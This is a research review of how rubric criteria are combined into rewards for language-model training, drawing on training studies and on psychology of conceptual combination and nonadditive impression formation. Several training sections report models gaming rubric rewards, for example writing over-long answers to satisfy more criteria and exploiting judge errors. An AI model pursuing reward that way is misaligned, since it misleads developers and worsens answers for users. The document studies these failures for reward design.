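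An arrow can shrink a criterion's contribution but can't reverse its sign. Reproducing the crossover interaction in the earlier example therefore takes two criteria. One adds 1 point for confidence only if the answer is right, and the other subtracts 1 point for confidence only if the answer is wrong. Together they reproduce the interaction exactly, but someone has to think to include both.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from educational testing. It treats criteria like exam questions that all measure one underlying quality z. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer meets the criterion with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion.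 The reward is the value of z that best explains the verdicts on all the criteria, given a prior that favors values near 0.

Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can then receive different rewards, depending on which ones they meet. The method still allows compensation. Meeting one more criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same, so the method can't represent a criterion that is a merit in one answer and a fault in another. It also assumes that the verdicts are independent once z is known. In the researchers' data, z explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and the rest was concentrated in pairs with similar wording.

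### What happens in training

Several research groups have trained the same model on the same criteria and changed only the aggregation rule. Most used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of those answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, with three runs for each rule. It then measured the model's answers in two ways, using criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the training didn't use, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly.

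*AdvancedIF* (2025) tested a reward equal to the share of instruction-following criteria an answer meets against a reward of 1 for meeting all of them and 0 otherwise. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a weighted sum with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score each criterion continuously, using the log-odds of "yes" over "no". Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, because the gap between a judge's scores for success and failure may be large on one criterion and small on another. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. Rescaling the scores to equalize the gaps made rankings less accurate, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps. The researchers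 instead clip all the scores for a prompt to a range between a typical low score and a typical high one, which limits how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers.

| Study | Trained model and measure | Weighted sum or average | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B, appropriateness | 26.0 | Groups with unchanged wording 34.9; one overall score 36.7; ProRubric 36.8 |
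| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average of medical, writing and legal benchmarks | 66.4 | Hard gates 64.0; GEAR 72.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, same benchmarks | 66.6 | Hard gates 64.1; GEAR 73.9 |
| *AdvancedIF* | Instruction-following score | 53.6 | All or nothing 58.1; equal mix of the two 55.7 |
| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | KMed-31B, HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | One overall score 50.5 |
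| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | Same, adjusted for length | 3.8 | One overall score 31.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct, WritingBench | 45.8 | Probabilities 48.5; clipped scores 52.2 |
| Yazdani and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, share of criteria met on four datasets | 73.4 | Item response model 75.1 |

The medical results show how a weighted sum can mislead developers. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Making answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

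No aggregation rule brought appropriateness back to its level before training. ProRubric still produced answers three times as long as the untrained model's, because adding material to satisfy another group still raised the reward. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as requiring every criterion (36.3 against 36.8), so the benefit seems to come from no longer adding up separate scores for each criterion, rather than from strictness. The wording of the criteria mattered more in science, where changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points and ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. In writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

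The results for KMed-31B show that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. After 200 training steps, the model trained on the weighted sum gave answers about twice as long as the one trained on an overall score, and met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, against 72.9%. It scored higher on HealthBench Hard before the adjustment for length and far lower after it. A developer who counts only how many criteria an answer meets would keep the weighted sum. The item response model's gain is also on this kind of measure, so it isn't evidence of less compensation. That gain also comes from only one training run per rule, and with two other models the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points.

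The results for hard gates seem to conflict. All-or-nothing rewards did best in *AdvancedIF*, but Lv and colleagues found that hard gates did worse than a plain sum. One likely reason is that an instruction-following test also requires an answer to meet every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward matched how answers were scored. GEAR used the same graphs as the hard gates but blocked only part of the credit, and it beat the sum on all three benchmarks. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's 72.9% of the time, excluding ties.

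Changing the aggregation rule makes less difference when nobody trains on the scores. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held criteria and verdicts fixed while evaluating answers, and found no consistent gain from new weights or from aggregating in a hierarchy. This may be because existing answers seldom exploit compensation, whereas reinforcement learning searches for answers that do. Some changes to the rule also make little difference in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, including weights for the criteria had almost no effect on the trained model.

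### Context that changes a feature's weight

Gates and graphs deal with criteria that an answer meets or fails. Another kind of rule keeps a sum over features but lets the context change how much each one counts, as theories of configural weighting do for human judgment. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, apply this idea to robots. A robot arm can safely pass over a stove that is off but should keep away from a hot one. They argue that the person's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, and that only the importance of distance from the stove has changed. Their reward is

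R(s) = Σ θᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

Here s is the state of the scene, φᵢ is a basic feature such as distance from the stove, and θᵢ is a fixed weight. The calibrated feature φ′ᵢ is a small network that adjusts the basic feature to the context.

To train each network, the researchers show a person two scenes and ask which one better respects that network's feature alone, or whether they are equal. If the stove is off in both scenes, the person calls them equal at any distance, which is evidence that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. Ordinary choices between scenes then determine the weights θ, and the same networks can serve people with different priorities.

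The simulations used an arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared calibrated features with networks that learned from overall preferences, on one task or many, without information about which features the context affects. When the weights were learned from only 5 to 10 choices, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate, and they needed a tenth as many choices to reach the same accuracy. The simulated users followed a rule of exactly this form, so the experiment shows how much data a correct rule can save, but not whether people follow one.

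Twelve people then taught the system their own preferences about distance from a hot stove and about distance from a person when the robot carries a sharp utensil. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than features that ignored context. Their preferences differed, so a single rule fitted to everyone would have been wrong for many of them. For distance from a person, six had broadly the same preference and the other six described five variants. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and five had their own variants.

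A confident tone in a wrong answer is harder to describe in this way, because the error turns confidence from a merit into a fault rather than making it less important. The network for a calibrated feature could learn this reversal, since it takes the whole scene as input. But a rule that allows any function of a feature and its context has the same weakness as an additive rule with an unlimited list of features.

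### Knowing the rule and judging the criteria

A rule helps only if someone can specify it correctly in advance. On Lv and colleagues' medical benchmark, their original graphs scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum. When they rewired the graphs at random, keeping the number and types of arrows, the score fell to 55.8. Two people checked 180 arrows and found 91.7% valid, but they didn't check for missing arrows. No aggregation rule can make up for a criterion that the rubric omits. The medical rubrics described above, for example, had no criterion against unnecessary high-risk tests, so recommending one didn't lower the score until ProRubric's failure clauses were added.

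Strict rules also discard information about partial success. When ProRubric put all the criteria into one group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers generated during training. GRPO learns nothing from such a set, because no answer is above the average. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. In Lv and colleagues' 300 human-labeled cases, hard gates preserved 23% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites held, compared with 65% for GEAR.

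A judge's error on a criterion changes the reward more when that criterion controls the rest of the reward. If a judge wrongly fails a perfect answer on the critical criterion in the 13-point rubric, the answer loses 5/13 of its reward under a weighted sum and all of it under a gate. If an answer must meet every criterion and the judge is right 95% of the time on each, independently, a perfect answer passes 77% of the time with 5 criteria and 57% with 11. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that was right on 95.0% of individual criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, with rubrics of only about three criteria each.

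The same arithmetic can favor a strict rule when the answer is bad. If the judge errs on 5% of criteria, an answer that fails two criteria passes an all-or-nothing test only 0.25% of the time, because the judge must be wrong about both. Under a weighted sum, the answer gets some undeserved credit about 10% of the time. *AdvancedIF* suggests this kind of noise as one reason all-or-nothing rewards did better.

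This protection is weaker if a single criterion controls the gate, or if the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. Yu and colleagues' judge gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of the criteria when tested on answers designed to exploit its weaknesses. The rate was 21.2% without the deterministic checks they use wherever a criterion allows. One such mistake on a criterion that controls the gate restores the credit for everything else in the answer.

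## The view that a combination has properties its parts lack

On the third view, sums, gates and graphs of criteria are all unreliable, because a combination can have properties that none of its parts has, and can lack properties that a part has on its own. The evidence comes mainly from research on conceptual combination, which is how people form a concept such as "pet fish" from simpler ones. Psychologists in this field usually study how well a thing fits a concept, not how much people like it, so applying their findings to preferences requires further argument.

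### The pet fish problem

Many everyday concepts have no strict definition. Psychologists have proposed that people represent a concept by a prototype, a description of its typical members, and judge other things by how closely they resemble it. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, although both are clearly birds. Researchers first modeled combinations of such concepts with fuzzy sets, in which a thing can have any degree of membership between 0 and 1. Under the minimum rule, a thing's degree of membership in a combination of two sets is the smaller of its degrees of membership in each.

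In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith published a counterexample, which Coecke and Lewis (2015) illustrated with numbers in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*. A goldfish has a typicality of 0.5 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, but 0.9 as a pet fish. The minimum rule and averaging both give 0.5 for the combination, and multiplying gives 0.25. The numbers are only illustrative, but all three rules fail whenever something fits the combination better than it fits either part.

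Some other formula could turn two scores of 0.5 into 0.9, but it would do the same for every pair of concepts. Hampton's *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* reports that for phrases such as "a sport that is also a game", something on the borderline of both categories tends to be on the borderline of the combination too. So two scores of 0.5 should give 0.9 for the goldfish as a pet fish, but about 0.5 for a borderline sport and game. Hampton's *The combination of prototype concepts* relates the difference to how much the categories overlap, which the two scores don't measure. Few pets are fish and few fish are pets, but many sports are games.

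The comparison assumes that typicality and membership depend on the same underlying similarity. Osherson and Smith suggested instead that prototypes determine only how typical a member is, while a core of defining features determines what belongs to the category. Hampton's evidence against this separation includes an experiment with shapes halfway between an A and an H. People were more willing to accept such a shape as a "red H" when its color was a more typical red, even when the shape was clearly red.

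### Changing one attribute at a time

Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, proposed a rule that combines the contents of concepts instead of their typicality scores. In their selective modification model, a prototype is a list of attributes such as color and shape. Each attribute has some number of votes, divided among its possible values according to how salient they are. It also has a weight for how well it distinguishes members of the category from other things. In their illustration, the prototype of an apple has these entries:

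- color, with a weight of 1: 25 votes for red and 5 for green
- shape, with a weight of 0.5: 15 votes for round and 5 for cylindrical
- texture, with a weight of 0.25: 25 votes for smooth and 5 for rough

To find how typical an object is, the model takes the votes it shares with the prototype on each attribute. It subtracts the votes that only the prototype has and those that only the object has, and multiplies the result by the attribute's weight. A particular brown apple has 30 votes for brown, 20 for round and 30 for smooth, so its typicality as an apple is

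1 × (0 − 30 − 30) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = −53.75.

The adjective "brown" changes only the color entry. All 30 color votes move to brown, and the weight of color rises, in this illustration from 1 to 2. The same object's typicality as a brown apple is then

2 × (30 − 0 − 0) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 66.25.

The table gives the rounded results for this object and for a red one that is otherwise identical.

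| Object | As an apple | As a red apple | As a brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
| Brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

Both objects fit the matching phrase better than they fit "apple", as the goldfish does with "pet fish". The brown apple gains 120 points and the red one only 45. The gain was also larger in earlier experiments when the adjective was unusual for the noun.

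To test the model, Smith and colleagues asked 30 students to list the properties of various fruits and another 30 to list those of vegetables, and built the prototypes from the lists. Another 30 people rated how good an example each item was of ten concepts, such as "vegetable" and "red vegetable". The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged about 0.70, and 0.88 for the four vegetable phrases with adjectives. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", which the researchers attribute to having hardly any white or long fruits on the list. The model fit the ratings best when it multiplied the weight of the attribute named by the adjective by about 4 for fruits and 8 for vegetables, so that attribute mattered far more in the phrase than in the noun alone.

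An adjective can also change attributes it doesn't name, as "wooden" changes the expected size of a spoon. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. Smith and colleagues reply that people may be remembering wooden spoons they have seen. Even so, someone couldn't work out the size from knowing only what spoons are usually like and what "wooden" means.

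### How combinations lose and gain attributes

Hampton's composite prototype model allows for these wider changes. In this model, people first pool the attributes of both concepts and give each attribute an importance that is roughly the average of its importance for the two. They then drop attributes of low importance but keep any that are necessary for either concept, so a pet fish must have gills if every fish must. When two attributes clash, people usually drop one of them, and they always keep a necessary attribute over one that isn't. Finally, they may add attributes that neither concept had.

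Hampton applies the model to the original problem with four attributes.

| | Pet | Fish | Pet fish | Guppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Habitat** | Home | Sea, lake or river | Home | Home |
| **Eaten by people** | No | Often | No | No |
| **Breathing** | Lungs | Gills | Gills | Gills |
| **Limbs** | Four legs | Fins | Fins | Fins |

A guppy has two of the four attributes listed for a pet, two of the four listed for a fish, and all four listed for a pet fish. The list for a pet fish leaves out the two attributes from each of the other lists that a guppy lacks.

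*Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories* (Hampton, 1996) gives examples of cancelled attributes, which a combination loses, and emergent attributes, which it gains. Pets are warm and cuddly, but pet fish are not, because being cuddly is incompatible with being a fish. Birds migrate, but pet birds don't. Pet birds also live in cages and may talk, which are emergent attributes because people ascribe neither property to pets or birds in general.

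In an earlier study, Hampton asked people to rate how important various attributes were for each of two concepts and for their combination. A weighted average of an attribute's importance for the two concepts predicted its importance for the combination well, with an average correlation of about 0.8. For pets that are birds, the prediction improved when Hampton included how consistent each attribute was with the other concept. For example, singing is more consistent with being a pet than migrating is. Few attributes were emergent, so most of what people believe about a combination comes from its parts, at least for familiar categories like these. The third view therefore depends on the exceptions being important.

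People know some emergent attributes from memory, such as that pet birds are kept in cages, and work out others by reasoning. Someone who hears of a pet skunk for the first time may infer that a vet has removed its scent glands. In a pilot study, Hampton asked people to imagine objects that don't exist, such as a fish that is also a vehicle. To steer the fish, some participants suggested putting control wires in its brain, while others suggested training it to respond to signals. For a fruit that is also furniture, some suggested replacing the rotting furniture every week, and others suggested breeding fruit that hardly decayed. Since nobody could have remembered such objects, the attributes must have come from reasoning about how they would work. People also gave quite different answers, so for some novel combinations there may be no shared human judgment for a reward model to match.

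### Chess as a sport that is a game

If people combined categories by taking their overlap, they would call something a sport that is also a game only if they judged it to be both a sport and a game. In a 1988 study, Hampton had 36 people judge whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, the same people judged which activities were sports that are also games. They included 25% of the games they had said were not sports and 54% of the sports they had said were not games, an effect psychologists call overextension. They excluded an activity they had placed in both categories only 11% of the time. Chess is a typical example of overextension. Hampton reports that most of the people who had judged chess to be a game but not a sport later accepted it as a sport that is also a game.

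Pooling the attributes of two concepts can let something belong to their combination without belonging to both concepts, even if no attribute is lost or gained. Suppose a sport needs at least two of three sporting attributes, and a game needs at least two of three others. The combination has all six attributes, and four might be enough to belong to it. If so, an activity with all three game attributes and one sporting attribute belongs to the combination without being a sport. The extra game attribute compensates for the missing sporting one, as a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another in a weighted-sum rubric.

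Overextension alone therefore favors a fixed rule over the third view. In the 1988 experiments, a formula that used only an item's membership in each of the two categories and the interaction between them explained about 94% of the variance in its membership in the combination. Hampton suggests that a geometric mean may best approximate this formula. *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories* reports experiments with colored letters and cartoon faces, chosen because such simple stimuli were unlikely to gain or lose attributes when combined. People overextended these categories too, more often with the faces than with the letters.

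Other results are harder to explain with such a rule. In one of Hampton's later studies, 74% of one group said a tree house was a dwelling, and 20% of a second group said it was not a building. Yet everyone in a third group accepted it as "a dwelling that is not a building", and no average of 74% and 20% can reach 100%. In another case, nobody in one group called a mushroom a fruit and 50% of another group called it a vegetable, but 90% of a third group said it was a fruit or a vegetable. Such results were very rare for combinations without "not" or "or", although Hampton notes that his choice of materials may be the reason. A fixed rule may therefore work for most pairs of categories and fail badly for a few, and the scores for the parts don't indicate which ones.

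### Whether prototypes compose

Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, use the same example to argue that concepts are not prototypes. People can form and understand an unlimited number of new complex concepts. Fodor and Lepore think this is possible only if concepts are compositional, meaning that the content of a complex concept follows from the contents of its parts and how they fit together. Prototypes aren't compositional, as the pet fish shows, so concepts can't be prototypes. In their view, few conclusions in cognitive science are as secure as this one.

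Fodor and Lepore's argument is about what concepts are, but one of its premises is useful to the third view. If they are right, what people expect of pet fish doesn't follow from what they expect of pets and of fish, even if "pet fish" simply means something that is both. Preferences plausibly depend on those expectations, whether or not the expectations are part of the concept.

In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and Jönsson accept that prototypes are not strictly compositional, but argue that they can explain the same things as concepts that are. On Hampton's model, for example, people can interpret a new phrase by pooling the attributes of its parts, resolving conflicts between them, and filling gaps with general knowledge.

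Others defend compositionality by arguing that the parts have richer meanings. Del Pinal (2015), in *The Semantic Architecture of the Faculty of Language*, argues that most words have an internal structure. One component determines what the word refers to, while another plays no role in reference but affects how the word combines with others. He also argues that most non-compositional alternatives predict stages of language learning that speakers never seem to go through.

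Coecke and Lewis explicitly calculate a vector for "pet fish". They represent each concept as a list of six numbers, each measuring how strongly the concept has a particular attribute. For "pet" as an adjective, they add the vectors of three typical pets, a dog, a cat and a goldfish. They then multiply this total by the vector for "fish", one attribute at a time.

| Attribute | Pet (adjective) | Fish | Pet fish | Goldfish |
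|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cared for | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Vicious | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fluffy | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives in the sea | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in a house | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Multiplication removes fluffiness, because fish aren't fluffy, and living in the sea, because these pets don't live there. Coecke and Lewis measure typicality by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The cosine is 0.73 between goldfish and pet, 0.60 between goldfish and fish, and 0.94 between goldfish and pet fish. So a compositional rule can reproduce the pattern that contradicts the minimum rule.

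But the calculation depends on including the goldfish among the typical pets. If the total includes only the dog and the cat, "pet" has a 0 for scaly, so "pet fish" does too, and its similarity to the goldfish falls to 0.60. The first result therefore relies on some prior knowledge of pet fish. Coecke and Lewis describe a second method, for the phrase "pet which is a fish", that uses a different vector for "pet", with a small positive number for scaly, and gives a similarity of 0.90. Neither method can produce an attribute that is 0 for both concepts, such as living in a tank if people ascribe that only to the combination. Coecke and Lewis fitted the second method to Hampton's ratings almost perfectly, but they point out that the fit has no statistical significance because the method had more adjustable numbers than ratings to explain.

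The dispute is partly about how much information to count as part of each concept. If the concept of a pet includes what pets are like when they are fish, the prototype of a pet fish can follow from its parts, much as an additive rule can fit more cases when given extra features. For reward models, it matters more that none of the accounts calculates how typical a goldfish is as a pet fish from how typical it is as a pet and as a fish. Even those with an explicit combination rule apply it to the attributes of a pet and a fish.

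### From typicality to value

A goldfish can be a typical pet fish without anyone liking it, so findings about typicality aren't direct evidence about preferences. The argument for extending them to preferences is that people value a thing for the attributes they believe it has, and combining two things changes those attributes. If both premises are true, the values of the parts don't determine the value of the whole.

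Suppose two people each value a pet at 4 and a fish at 1, but for different reasons. Both like a pet because it is cuddly and lives at home, and a fish because it is colorful. They agree that a pet fish is colorful and lives at home but is not cuddly.

| | Cuddly | Lives at home | Colorful | Pet | Fish | Pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First person** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Second person** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

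No formula can turn values of 4 and 1 into 2 for one person and 4 for the other. The results differ because the pet fish has lost an attribute that one person cares about more than the other does. Both people value a thing by adding up the values of its attributes, so the difference doesn't come from how they combine values.

The conclusion doesn't establish how large the effect is. People may hardly care about the lost and gained attributes, or the values of those attributes may cancel out. The view can also explain too much, because after seeing a surprising rating, an analyst can always think of an emergent attribute to account for it. To avoid this, researchers could have one group list the attributes of each combination, a second say how much they value each attribute, and a third rate the combinations. If the first two groups' answers predicted the ratings no better than the values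 of the parts did, the view would be wrong about those combinations.

Combinations of social categories are closer to the judgments that matter for AI answers. Kunda, Miller and Claire (1990) studied combinations with conflicting implications, such as a Harvard-educated carpenter. People explained how someone might come to be both, and described such a person with attributes they didn't use for Harvard graduates or for carpenters. For example, they might infer that the person doesn't care much about money. Ratings of how likely each group was to have an attribute didn't fully predict the ratings for the combination. Hampton cites the same work for the idea that people infer a blind lawyer must be highly motivated to have overcome the obstacles involved.

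These findings seem to conflict with Anderson's experiments on likableness, in which adjectives describing a person hardly changed one another's contribution. Anderson's descriptions may have included few combinations that people considered surprising, which is where Kunda and colleagues found the most causal reasoning. Or people may infer new attributes without liking the person any more or less as a result. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need ratings of how much people like the combinations themselves.

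The philosopher G. E. Moore made the same claim about value, without relying on experiments, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he called it the principle of organic unities. His best-known example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this had great value, although the object alone has hardly any and awareness alone doesn't always have much. For Moore, the overall value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts plus a further value that it has as a whole. In the earlier example of confident and hesitant answers, this further value corresponds to the interaction of −2 for a confident wrong answer. Moore also held that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts, which rules out any general formula for calculating one from the other.

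The opposite assumption is that each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an act, whatever else is true of it. Shelly Kagan named this the "additive fallacy" in 1988. Moral philosophers often compare two cases that differ in a single factor, such as whether someone kills a person or lets them die. If the cases seem equally bad, they conclude that the factor never matters in itself. Kagan objected that this follows only if the additive assumption is true. A developer would make the same mistake by concluding that people prefer a confident tone in wrong answers because they prefer it in right ones.

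### What a reward model would need to represent

Suppose a patient asks an assistant to explain a biopsy result that shows cancer, and the answer is accurate but opens with a joke. People like accuracy and often like jokes, but here the joke makes the answer callous, which accurate explanations and jokes generally are not. A reward model has to represent that callousness, or something equivalent, to score the answer as people would.

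Separate scores for humor and accuracy would lose this information, and no formula for combining them could recover it, since an accurate and funny answer about cooking could get the same scores. A compositional preference model like the one from Go and colleagues would detect the problem only if a feature such as helpfulness happened to reflect it. An LLM judge that reads the whole answer at least has the necessary information.

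On this view, a reward model can still score new combinations correctly. The preference data may contain no jokes about a diagnosis but many rejected answers that were callous for other reasons. If the network represents the new answer as callous too, the weight it learned from those comparisons will lower the score. How well reward models generalize therefore depends largely on whether language models infer emergent attributes as people do.

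A reward model may score a callous answer that jokes about a diagnosis too highly for two reasons, which need different remedies. The network may fail to represent the answer as callous, in which case more comparisons between other callous and kind answers may not help. Or it may represent the callousness but have learned no preference against it, because callousness was rare in its preference data. More comparisons involving callous answers of any kind could then correct the score, even if none of them contained a joke about a diagnosis.

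## How far people's judgments depart from a sum

On the additive view, a good feature adds the same value whether it appears with a bad feature or with another good one. The most direct tests of this are psychology experiments about imaginary people with one good trait and one bad trait, and these show large interactions. But in data on real votes and awards for texts, interactions between the criteria that researchers tested hardly improve predictions.

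### Good traits beside bad ones

Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, tested the additive view with many more people and a wider range of adjectives than Anderson had used. He asked 300 students how much they would like people with different pairs of traits, on a scale from 1 (dislike very very much) to 9 (like very very much). A hundred students rated each of three sets of 25 pairs. Each pair in a set combined one of five adjectives with one of five others. Both groups of five ranged from very dislikable to very likable, for example from "phony" to "sincere" and from "mean" to "trustworthy".

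On a graph, the lines spread apart instead of running parallel, because a trait made more difference when the other trait was likable. In each set, at least 88% of the students individually showed this pattern. The values in the table come from a weighted average that Birnbaum fitted to the ratings, with a typical error of 0.05 points.

| | Second trait very bad | Second trait very good |
|---|---|---|
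| **First trait very bad** | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| **First trait very good** | 3.5 | 7.8 |

Replacing a very bad trait with a very good one adds 2.0 points if the other trait is very bad and 4.3 if it is very good, an interaction of 2.3 points. If the traits added, a person with one of each would score about 4.7, close to the neutral point of 5. The actual score is 3.5, which means people dislike that person. Later work that Birnbaum coauthored describes mixed pairs as only slightly more likable than two bad traits. That slightly overstates the effect in these data, where the mixed pair scores about a third of the way from two bad traits to two good ones.

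Even so, the interaction accounted for only 5% of the variance in the ratings. An additive model can fit such data closely and still misdescribe how nearly everyone judges. *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972) had already shown this with pairs of bad acts, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbor's dog. The additive predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 in one experiment and 0.95 in another. But 85 of the 100 people in the first experiment showed the same kind of interaction, and pairs got worse ratings than the model predicted when one act was much worse than the other. Birnbaum notes that any model in which worse acts lead to worse ratings would have correlated well with the data.

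### Separating the interaction from the scale

A change of scale can remove most of the interaction in the likableness ratings. Relabeling 1.5, 3.5 and 7.8 as 1, 2 and 3, for example, makes the table above additive. So the students' impressions might have been sums that they reported on an uneven scale.

Birnbaum first varied how people gave their judgments. One group rated dislike instead of liking, and another used 20 categories with examples at both ends. A third group marked a position on a line. A fourth used no numbers and chose from a list the pair of adjectives that seemed about as likable as the pair being judged. All four groups produced the same pattern.

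In the next experiment, 90 students used similar nine-point scales to rate people with two traits, as before, and to rate how much more they would like a person with one trait than a person with another. The ratings of differences fit simple subtraction well, so the students seemed to be using the scale evenly. But the two traits still interacted in the ratings of pairs, and any rescaling that removed this interaction would have created one in the ratings of differences.

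The last experiment needed weaker assumptions. Another 195 students rated which of two people they liked more, when each person had two traits. A rating of 5 meant liking both equally, and 9 meant liking the second person very very much more. The table gives the average rating minus 5 when the two people differed in only one trait.

| Difference between the two people | Both have a bad second trait | Both have a good second trait |
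|---|---|---|
| Sincere instead of phony | 1.31 (mean) | 2.42 (trustworthy) |
| Honest instead of deceitful | 1.26 (cruel) | 2.89 (dependable) |
| Loyal instead of malicious | 1.37 (obnoxious) | 2.58 (understanding) |

The difference seemed about twice as large to students when the second trait was good. Over four such comparisons, 170 of the 195 students leaned this way and 12 leaned the other way. If impressions were sums, students would give both comparisons in each row the same rating, even on a badly distorted scale, because equal differences would still get equal ratings.

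This is also the experiment closest to how developers train reward models. An additive reward would predict the same choice probabilities for both columns of the table. But the students rated the strength of a preference instead of making repeated choices, so the ratings can't be converted directly into log-odds.

The same experiment weakens the case that good traits simply add. In the original ratings, the lines for neutral and likable traits were nearly parallel. When Birnbaum inferred the underlying impressions from the comparisons, those lines continued to spread apart in two of the three sets. An uneven scale may therefore have hidden an interaction, a possibility Anderson no longer considers serious.

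### Giving more weight to the worse trait

Birnbaum's configural-weight model describes the pattern with one extra number. For two traits with values sᵢ and sⱼ, the impression is

½(sᵢ + sⱼ) + ω|sᵢ − sⱼ|

This gives the better trait a weight of ½ + ω and the worse one a weight of ½ − ω. "Configural" means that a trait's weight depends on the other traits beside it. When ω is 0, the impression is an ordinary average. When ω is −½, only the worse trait counts, and when ω is +½, only the better one does. The values of 1.5, 3.5 and 7.8 above imply an ω of about −0.18, which gives the worse trait 68% of the weight.

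When people judge these imaginary persons, a bad trait reduces the value of a good one by about half. Their judgments therefore fall between a sum, in which the good trait would keep its full value, and a gate, in which it would lose all of it. An earlier version of the model, with the same one extra parameter, accounted for about 80% of the variance that constant-weight averaging left unexplained, so most of the departure from a sum follows a fixed rule.

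Anderson responded by keeping the averaging model but letting each trait's weight depend on its value, so that very bad traits always count heavily. According to Birnbaum, Anderson had once blamed the rating scale for a similar interaction in judgments of disturbed behavior, then reinterpreted the same data using unequal weights. Birnbaum's results couldn't distinguish between the two accounts. Anderson's needs a separate weight for each level of likableness, which makes it more flexible and harder to disprove. Neither account is additive, because both give up the constant weights that made averaging additive.

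Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992), in *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation*, tried to explain why bad traits affect impressions more than good ones. They asked 135 students to imagine 100 people with a given trait or pair of traits and say how many they would dislike very much, dislike, feel neutral about, and so on. The answers were less spread out for bad traits than for good ones. Hardly any cruel people are likable, while some intelligent people are unpleasant, so people can predict how much they will like someone better from "cruel" than from "intelligent".

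In their account, someone judging a mixed pair picks a value that balances two risks. One is that the person is more likable than that value, going by the bad trait alone. The other is that the person is less likable, going by the good trait alone. If the spreads are symmetric, the chosen value is

r = (s₁/σ₁ + s₂/σ₂) / (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)

where s is the average likableness of people with a trait and σ is the spread. The estimated spreads were 0.71 for very bad traits and 1.09 for very good ones. Leaving aside the initial impression, which the full model includes, the bad trait gets 61% of the weight. That is in the same direction as the 68% above, though somewhat weaker.

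Mellers and colleagues contrast this with the explanation that people may give the worse trait more weight because trusting someone unpleasant does more harm than avoiding someone pleasant. Both explanations could be partly right, and both imply that the weights should vary with the task. Mellers and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had performed well once and poorly once were judged to have high ability. A good performance is hard to produce by accident, but even an able person can perform poorly when tired. A developer therefore can't assume that faults always count for more than merits. For example, one brilliant idea might redeem an otherwise weak answer to a request for ideas, even though one dangerous instruction might ruin an otherwise good medical answer.

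### Traits that reverse each other's effects

In the experiments described so far, a good trait always made a person more likable, although by different amounts. A few of Birnbaum's trait pairs were exceptions. Students liked self-confident people more than shy ones unless the other trait was malice, in which case they liked the shy person more. Birnbaum suggests that people expect someone self-confident to act on the malice.

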